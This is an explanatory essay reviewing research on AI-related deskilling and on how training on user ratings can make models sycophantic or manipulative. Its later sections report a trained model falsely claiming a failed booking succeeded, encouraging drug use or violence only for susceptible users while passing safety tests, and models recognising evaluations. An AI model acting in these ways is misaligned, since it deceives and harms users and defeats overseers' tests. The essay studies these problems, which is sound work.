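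Each of these requires a different experiment. To measure effort, researchers can time people, ask how hard they worked or record their brain activity while they use the AI. To test learning, they can randomly assign beginners to practise with or without AI and then test everyone without it. To show that people lose a skill, researchers would need to recruit people who already have it, randomly assign half of them to use AI for months, and test everyone without AI before and after. Most of the good evidence concerns learning, partly because experiments on skill loss take so long.

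A 2025 MIT Media Lab study of essay writing mainly measured effort, using scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people. Those who wrote with ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered less of them, according to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026). Weaker connectivity is to be expected in people who do less of the writing, and it is not a sign of brain damage. The ChatGPT users also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, which would be more worrying, but only 18 people took part in that last session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of the results in their *Comment on* the study.

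### Practising with a chatbot, then losing it

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and others ran a much larger test of learning in high-school maths classes, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. Nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey practised with a plain chatbot, a tutoring chatbot or no AI. Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4, but the tutor had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The pupils then sat an exam without AI.

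An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely prevented this harm, but it did not raise exam scores nearly as much as practice scores. Practice scores are therefore a poor guide to what pupils learn with an AI.

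Pupils with the plain chatbot often copied its answers, including wrong ones, and misjudged how much they had learned, according to PsyPost. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, but this might not help much, because copying a correct answer gives a pupil no more practice than copying a wrong one.

Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower on average and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The programmers without AI had encountered more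 errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them on their own.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the chatbot. Four people had it write all their code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, though they took just two and a half minutes longer than the first group. Two people had the chatbot write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

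Newer coding agents, which can build a whole program from one request, leave the user with even less to do. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website. Those who used an agent could recall and explain much less of their own code than those who used a chatbot.

In their own experiment, Oertel and her co-authors had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one piece of code alone and another with a chatbot. They then planted errors in both and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone and finished 20% faster. Understanding was clearly worse among those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. They did not know their own code well enough to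 repair it, though they hadn't necessarily become worse programmers.

### Giving up sooner

Learning also depends on being willing to struggle with a problem for a while. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Two experiments used fractions and one used reading comprehension. Participants in the AI groups could consult GPT-5 while they practised and get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

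| Final three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying from the AI. They removed 43 people from the comparison group and only six from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

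Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than it used to. People may also skip problems because they have had less practice or are annoyed at losing the tool. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect might disappear by the next day or build up over months of use.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well at the start, but the AI users chose how to use it, so the difference between them may partly reflect how much they cared about the task.

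A later experiment found no clear harm from a chatbot that gave full answers only when explicitly asked. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 British adults practise fractions. The chatbot explained how to approach a problem unless the user requested the solution, and fewer than 40% of the people given only this chatbot ever requested one. On the final test, that group solved 62% of problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The estimated difference is too imprecise to rule out a moderate harm, but having to ask for solutions may have kept more people working through the problems themselves.

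Maier and colleagues also showed some participants a short note after each problem about how much of the work they had handed to the AI and what this meant for their practice. These participants asked for fewer full answers and solved roughly 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for AI users who saw no notes. The improvement only just passed the researchers' planned statistical test. Awarding more points for using less help had no clear effect on test scores.

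### Help that teaches

AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people practising maths, those who received worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI writing tool can improve people's writing skill even though they put in less effort. Perhaps people learn from seeing a better version of their own paragraph, as they do when an editor returns a draft.

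Replacing plain chatbots with ones that withhold answers may not be a simple fix for schools, because restrictions can backfire. In an experiment with university students, Mira Fischer and co-authors found that those with unrestricted access to an AI tutor gradually worked it into their studying, while those with restricted access used it in intense bursts that interrupted their learning. The tutor helped most when students knew little at the start and were good at managing their own studies.

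Some people manage their own use of AI poorly. Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues gave 216 chess-club members 12 weeks of online training, as Glessmer (2026) describes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Those who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those whose training program decided when to help improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The learners with help on demand knew they were relying on it too much, yet used it more and more, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Both groups had the same purpose-built chess tutor, so the experiment is better evidence about the timing of help than about chatbots. Still, it lasted far longer than most experiments on language models.

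Time spent thinking before asking may matter more for learning than the number of requests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles. Most of them could use a simulated AI that revealed one correct position per request. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked for help made no clear difference. But people who persist before asking may learn faster anyway.

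### What happens outside experiments

The best long-run evidence comes from ALEKS, an online maths platform used in American schools and colleges. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of its records. They could not see who used a chatbot, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT in seconds, but a graph problem requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots to avoid work, they should have sped up mainly on word problems.

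In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In college placement tests, the time gap appeared when students worked unsupervised but not when they were supervised.

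The students also seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a student who would once have got 60% right would now get about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Chatbot use easily explains both results, which a change in the curriculum or a weaker intake of students could hardly do.

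The evidence on learning is less secure than the evidence on study time, because it comes from only 6,698 answers and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS. Other kinds of usage data won't easily settle the question, because it is much harder to see people forming new skills in records of AI use than to see them applying skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out this limitation and does not claim that AI has been proved to erode learning at scale. The ALEKS study is the strongest sign so far that AI might be eroding learning in one subject.

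Evidence that people lose skills they once had is thinner, and the most striking example does not involve a language model. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes experienced doctors at several centres who began using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the drop might also reflect changes in the patients or the doctors' workload. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence about how years of using a chatbot affect someone's writing or reasoning.

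### Accepting answers without checking them

People can also have a skill and not use it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They tested this on 1,372 people with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

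In the first experiment, some people worked alone and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

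The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Trusting the chatbot could be a sensible policy. If it is right on a share *p* of the questions, a person with access to it can expect to score 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent. When *p* is about 0.36, this equals the 45.8% that people scored alone. On these puzzles, people would therefore do better with a chatbot that was right four times in ten than without one, provided they kept treating it the same way. Real chatbots are right much more often, and participants presumably knew that from experience.

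People often did not notice when the chatbot was wrong. Those with access to it were more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), and getting more wrong answers from it did not clearly reduce their confidence. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. People can evidently check more carefully when they have a reason to, but those who ask a chatbot about a pension or a rash rarely find out right away whether its answer was correct.

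### When losing a skill is a fair trade

People have used tools in place of their own skills before, mostly without regret. Few adults do long division by hand, and a student who uses a calculator in a physics lesson has more attention left for physics. Much AI use is similar. A researcher who has a chatbot format her references for a journal may forget the formatting rules, but she won't miss knowing them.

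Oertel and colleagues cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory. Most drivers are still better off using it, because it is nearly always right and nearly always available, and they soon notice its mistakes, for example when they arrive at the wrong village. By contrast, when a doctor misses an adenoma, it may be years before anyone finds out.

The trade is also worse for people who have not yet learned the skill. Liu and colleagues point out that pupils need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions for them. An adult who forgets fractions keeps whatever she learned with their help, but a child who never learns them may miss out on algebra too, before he is old enough to know whether he wants it. It is also hard to call the trade fair when people don't know what they are giving up, as with the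 Turkish pupils who misjudged how much they were learning.

The reply fails most clearly when people lose the skills they need to check the AI. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can give a false answer that reads just like a true one. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, the skill programmers need to catch faulty AI code. Anthropic, which supported the research, argues that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

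*Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a person's debt is the gap between what their work demands and what they can do unaided. They fill that gap with AI output that they could not reproduce, verify or correct. For example, a junior developer might ship more features every month with an AI's help. Her manager sees rising output and she gets a good performance review, but the debt becomes visible only when the program fails in a way the AI can't fix. The model explains why neither of them would expect that failure, though it doesn't prove that such cases are common.

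Checking an answer can take much less skill than producing it. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and a traveller can compare a chatbot's train times with the timetable. Programmers can run automatic tests, and a second AI can review the first one's work. People could therefore lose many skills and still keep AI under control, as long as they can independently check whether it is right. They often can't do this for a diagnosis, a legal strategy or an argument about what a company should do next year. A second AI may make the same mistakes as the first, and if the two disagree, somebody has to decide which is right.

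As AI models improve, their work needs less checking, but it also becomes harder for people to stay good at checking it. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 1,000 AI-written prescriptions a year and one of them is dangerous. She may see only correct ones for eleven months, and by then she has had little practice at spotting dangerous mistakes. *Cognitive Debt* recommends deliberate practice, such as working through some cases by hand or taking tests without AI. This takes up some of the time that the AI saves, so an employer who counts only prescriptions per hour will be tempted to cut it.

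## Why might training produce an AI that steers its users?

Training a language model on users' ratings makes highly rated replies more common, whatever the reason for the ratings. Users usually rate a reply highly because it is correct or gives useful advice. But replies also change the people who rate them, so a model can earn high ratings by changing what users want.

Training can produce an AI that steers its users even if nobody at the company intends it and the model has no wish to control anyone. If praise leaves users wanting more praise, and they then rate praise highly, training can favour it in the same way that it favours correct spelling.

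### Pleasing users or changing them

A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let *s* stand for the user's state, meaning the beliefs, moods and tastes that affect their ratings, and let *a* stand for the AI's reply. The reward is *r*(*s*, *a*), because the same reply can please one person and annoy another. The reply also moves the user to a new state, *s*′. If the AI's next reply is *a*′, the total reward over two conversations is

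*r*(*s*, *a*) + *r*(*s*′, *a*′).

The first reply affects both terms. It earns its own rating, and it changes the person who will rate the second one.

Suppose Nadia shows a chatbot a chapter of her novel, and another a week later. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 1, for frank criticism and flattery. She might react to flattery in two ways.

| Reply | First conversation | Second conversation | Total |
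|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Flattery, if she comes to want it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Flattery, if she tires of it | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If flattery in one conversation makes Nadia want it in the next, the result of training depends on how many conversations are scored together. Training that scores one conversation at a time favours frankness, which scores 0.6 against 0.5 for flattery. Training that scores both conversations together favours flattery, which totals 1.4 against 1.2 for frankness. Flattery is no more useful in the second conversation, but it scores higher because the first one changed what Nadia wants, and her novel may be worse for it.

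Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so an AI loses 100 points for the first one it shows him. But seeing it turns Bob into a believer, who awards 100 points for each one after that. The AI's total score returns to zero at the second step and becomes positive at the third. An AI trained to maximise its total score over three or more steps would therefore convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

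Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two states and the AI can move them permanently from the first to the second. If the AI can get a higher average reward in the second state than it ever could in the first, moving the person maximizes its total reward over a long enough period. A large initial loss of reward only means the period has to be longer.

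Researchers call the period over which training adds up rewards its horizon. With a short horizon, an AI gains nothing from Nadia's future ratings, so it has no reason to change her tastes. But if she likes flattery at first and then tires of it, as in the last row of the table, flattery earns more reward over the short horizon (0.7 against 0.6), while frankness earns more over the long one (1.2 against 1.0). Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes readers trust the website less later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

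### Whose wishes should count

Some influence of this kind is welcome. A piano pupil may hate the first month of scales and love playing a year later, and a good teacher keeps her going through that month. The numbers in her case could be the same as in Bob's. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in their own example seem desirable. A developer therefore can't find the harmful cases just by looking for replies that change what people want.

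The developer has to decide which version of the person should judge the AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find serious faults in all of them. Letting people judge each moment as they experience it leads to Bob's conversion. Letting the final Bob judge everything is worse, because the earlier Bob's objections, however strong, no longer count against the AI. Letting the original Bob judge protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he starts as a believer, under this rule the AI should keep him one, and even pull him back if he begins to doubt.

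Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which the AI may influence a person only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no AI. In Bob's case, this rule leaves nothing the AI is allowed to do. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. That seems right, but an AI trained on user ratings is adjusted to get better ratings from the people it helps, which doesn't usually happen to friends and teachers.

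### Why flattery can win straight away

Training can encourage flattery even when replies are rated individually, as in OpenAI's account of its training, rather than across conversations, as in the two-conversation example. Many people like flattery immediately, and they rate a reply before they know how it will turn out. Dana, whose chatbot took her side against her manager, could give it a thumbs-up that evening and discover six months later that she should have stayed.

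Users also can't see everything an AI does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A chatbot tried to book a trip for a simulated user, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it told them about the failure. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

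The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if users wanted to hear it. In political conversations, it learned to agree even with extreme views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks.

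Unsurprisingly, a model learns to encourage drug use if every simulated user rewards it for doing so. Williams and colleagues therefore made the therapy test more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and earlier remarks. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice.

A model can get higher ratings by treating susceptible users differently, as another invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 20 of them are susceptible. Ordinary users rate sensible advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users rate them 0.2 and 0.9. Giving everyone sensible advice scores 788 in total, and giving everyone encouragement scores 116. Giving sensible advice to the 980 ordinary users and encouragement to the 20 susceptible ones scores 802. A developer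 watching the average rating would see it rise by less than 2% and might mistake this for a small improvement in quality.

Ordinary safety tests could easily miss the change. In the 2% experiment, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests did not contain the clues that set off the bad behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking test, however, the chatbot trained with this filter stopped lying but learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

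These experiments show what a certain kind of feedback can do to a model, but not how many real people give such feedback. The susceptible users were simulated and generally described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers report that the result held without such an obvious label. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried longer horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. The results are therefore evidence that immediate ratings can teach manipulation, but they provide little evidence about an AI that gradually changes what its users want.

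### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

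Training optimises a weighted mix of signals, so adding one can reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.3 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.48. At 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. The change happens once the weight on ratings passes 62.5%, and a developer who increases it in small steps may see no warning before then.

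OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests generally gave good results, and none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who had the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since called wrong.

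User approval therefore favoured the flattering model twice, once during training and again when OpenAI decided whether to release it. A company that removed ratings from training could still end up with a flattering model if it built several versions and kept the one users preferred.

OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode shows only that people liked the model in a short test, not that the model had given them a taste for flattery, so it is closer to the clickbait problem than to Bob's conversion. OpenAI's first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

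### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The best evidence that people both like sycophancy and change because of it comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, humans approved 39% of the time. The researchers describe the models' rate as 48% higher, but their plotted results suggest a gap of 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

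The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In an example from KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), someone had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Reddit users said visitors should take their rubbish home, while an AI replied that hanging it on a tree branch was perfectly reasonable.

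The Reddit comparison is slightly biased against the models. The researchers chose only posts with a human approval rate of zero, so every disagreement with the community counts as sycophancy, even if the community was too harsh. But Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used other human judges. The models also approved 47% of the time when users described lying, forging a signature or other harmful behaviour, which is harder to excuse as a difference of opinion.

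The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute, read either an approving or a disapproving reply, and wrote to the other person. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or did not. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where willingness to repair the relationship was 21% and 28% lower.

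The approving AI also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person. They did so in 50% of messages, compared with 75% with the disapproving AI. One reason may be that the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A cool, machine-like tone did not weaken the effect, and neither did telling people that an AI had written the reply.

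Participants rated the approving replies as 9% to 15% better in quality. They also trusted the AI more and, in the live conversations, said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These participants seem to have mistaken agreement for an independent judgement, which would make them less likely to discount it as flattery.

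The experiments compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved and had no neutral condition. Some of the difference may therefore have come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any AI. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The AI heard only one side, as chatbots usually do, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they made up with anyone.

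Even so, the experiments show that a reply can change the user within one conversation, and that users prefer the replies that do this. Claude users also gave higher ratings to conversations with potential for disempowerment, which fits the same pattern. There is much less evidence that flattery in one conversation makes users want more of it in the next. Users' stated willingness to return is a weak sign of this, and Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of warm chatbots faded over a month. For now, training that rewards what people already like too much is probably a greater danger than training that gives them new tastes.

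Through repeated training, an AI's influence on its users could shape later versions, even if the company scores only one reply at a time. Companies regularly retrain their models, partly on feedback from people who have been using earlier versions. If an early version gives some users a taste for agreement, their ratings will favour agreement in the next one. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about asking people for their preferences again, since a person whom an AI has already changed may ask for more of the same.

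### Do current models still flatter?

Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and developers have been working on the problem. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. The two GPT-5 scores are 64% and 72% lower than GPT-4o's.

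Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, were slightly more common. A model that criticised every plan would do very well on a sycophancy test but be useless to somebody with a good plan. Nadia, for example, needs to know which chapters work as well as which don't. A test should therefore penalise both faults.

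OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. For teenagers, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of emotional reliance. OpenAI built these tests from unusually difficult conversations, so the results don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

These results are good evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy by measuring it and training against it, but weaker evidence about what happens to users. A sycophancy score measures the AI's replies, and the mechanism also depends on how those replies change people. The experiments by Williams and colleagues give another reason for caution, because a model that treats 98% of people well can pass a test that includes no one like the other 2%.

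Models are getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI now looks for cases where a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of only about the task. A model that can tell when it is being graded could score well by avoiding flattery in tests and still flatter users elsewhere, although neither company reports that this explains its improved results.

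### Reasons for optimism

Developers now reward models for following written principles as well as for earning high ratings, so a model can be rewarded for frankness even when it displeases the user. This should help, but written rules are not enough by themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI's rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy and its training rewarded following them, but the model still became sycophantic because other training signals outweighed the rules and no release test checked for sycophancy.

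Users can also turn against a model that flatters them. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes how OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after people objected to it. Even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to avoid flattery if it expects to lose customers over it. This is the case in the table where Nadia tires of praise and a longer horizon favours frankness.

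Cheng and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy because people prefer it and it encourages them to use the product. The rollback and the falling test scores suggest this is too bleak, since OpenAI acted within days and without new regulation. But users were complaining about flattery they could see. The participants who called an approving AI objective would have had nothing to complain about, so customer complaints are much less likely to curb quiet agreement than gushing praise.

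### What the company is paid for

The incentive also depends on how a company makes money. Under a flat monthly subscription, each extra conversation uses computing power that the company pays for and brings in no extra revenue. In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company 5 cents. The company keeps $19 if the subscriber has 20 conversations that month, but loses $10 if they have 600. Companies sometimes limit use for this reason. In June 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, warned subscribers that they might lose access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under their plans if demand was too high.

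A subscription therefore gives a company little reason to prolong conversations, but it does give the company a reason to get people to renew. The company can do this by making the product useful or by making people feel that they couldn't cope without it. The most profitable subscriber might be someone who rarely uses the chatbot but feels unable to cancel.

Other customers pay by the amount of text. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a price of $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a customer sends to Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that it writes. More use and longer replies therefore bring in more revenue. But many of these customers are businesses that want a finished piece of work, such as a working program, which flattery won't help produce. A business that can compare several models on the same job also has good reason to choose one that finishes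 quickly.

Advertising creates a stronger incentive to keep people in conversation, because each extra minute is another chance to show an advertisement. Recommendation feeds already work this way. Carroll and colleagues note that the systems behind them usually treat engagement, such as clicks, as the reward. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told KIOS that sycophantic AI and social media both use "addictive, personalized feedback loops". A chatbot with advertisements would not have to be sycophantic, but its owner would earn less whenever it gave a short answer and suggested that the user call a friend.

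A company can create the same pressure without advertisements if it rewards its staff or its models for increasing use. When OpenAI considers a new model, it runs A/B tests that measure usage patterns as well as ratings. This is reasonable, since people use a better product more. But they may also use a product more because it agrees with them or has made them unsure of their own judgement, and the usage figure alone doesn't show why usage rose.

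## What would make an AI a parasite rather than a prosthesis?

Gyms, bookshops and chatbot companies all earn money from people who keep coming back, and most of those people are probably glad they did. A company's interest in keeping its users therefore makes its product parasitic only if the product also leaves them worse off.

### A test for parasitism

In biology, a parasite lives closely with a host of another species and benefits from the relationship while harming the host. Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*, by the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, gives the example of head lice, which feed on human blood, cause itching and provide no benefit. Gut bacteria also feed on what passes through their host, but they improve its digestion and immunity, so the relationship is a mutualism.

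A person's relationship with an AI is parasitic if it lasts, if something gains by drawing on the person, and if the person is worse off overall. One wrong answer about a train time doesn't meet this test because there is no lasting relationship. A chatbot that wastes its users' time and loses its maker money doesn't meet it either, because nobody gains. The harm to the person also has to outweigh the benefit, since almost everything useful has some drawback.

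The test doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Timms and Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding* describes a virus that infects gypsy moth caterpillars. Healthy caterpillars may hide in the bark or climb down to the soil, but infected ones climb up the tree, die and liquefy, which releases the virus. The virus doesn't plan this, and training could similarly produce a chatbot that harms its users for the company's benefit without anyone intending it.

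It is harder to choose the baseline for judging whether a person is worse off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) compares each side's position with having no interaction. For a person who already uses an AI, that could mean either that they had never started or that they stop today, and the AI could count as a parasite by one baseline but not the other.

Suppose Leo uses a companion app and his wellbeing is 50 out of 100. It would fall to 40 if he lost the app tomorrow, but it would be 60 if he had never used it. The app has harmed him, since he would be ten points better off if he had never started. The ten points he would lose by stopping show how hard it would be to leave. If researchers only asked users how they would feel about losing an app, one that made people unable to cope without it would look very beneficial. This is one reason why the protests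 over GPT-4o can't show whether it was good for the protesters.

A randomised trial can estimate how people would have done without an AI only if some participants go without one. Few of the long experiments on chatbots had a group without AI, though the three-week trial that compared companion chatbots with word games did.

A relationship can also be unfair without being parasitic. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) warns that a mutualism can become exploitative if one side shifts its burdens onto others or takes a disproportionate share of the benefits. Suppose a subscriber is £5 a month better off with a chatbot and the company makes £50 a month from her data. She may deserve a better deal, but she would be £5 a month worse off if she left, whereas a parasite's host would have been better off without it.

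### Who or what could be the parasite?

People who call AI a parasite often don't say which part of it they mean. There are at least four candidates.

| Possible parasite | What it could gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Money, data and loyal customers | It may gain just as much from users it helps |
| The model | Continued use, and influence on how later models turn out | It may have no interests to serve |
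| The persona | More conversations in which it appears | It disappears unless someone calls it up again |
| A pattern of text | More copies of itself | It gains only in the sense that a gene does |

Spurrett argues in *The Extended Cuckoo* that anything with something to gain, including a company or a state, can exploit someone. Spurrett notes that some people would add cultural replicators, such as ideas that spread by being copied. What counts as a gain depends on the exploiter. A company gains money, while a gene gains by being copied more often, even though it has no desires.

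It is hardest to tell whether the model itself benefits. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* points out that AI systems depend on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, among other things, but that doesn't show that they benefit. A car also depends on people for fuel and repairs without benefiting from them. A model could benefit if it had experiences or aims of its own, which nobody has established. It could also "gain" in the way a gene does, if people's attachment keeps it running or leads developers to build later models like it. Users' attachment to GPT-4o led OpenAI to restore it in August 2025, though this kept it available for only about six more months.

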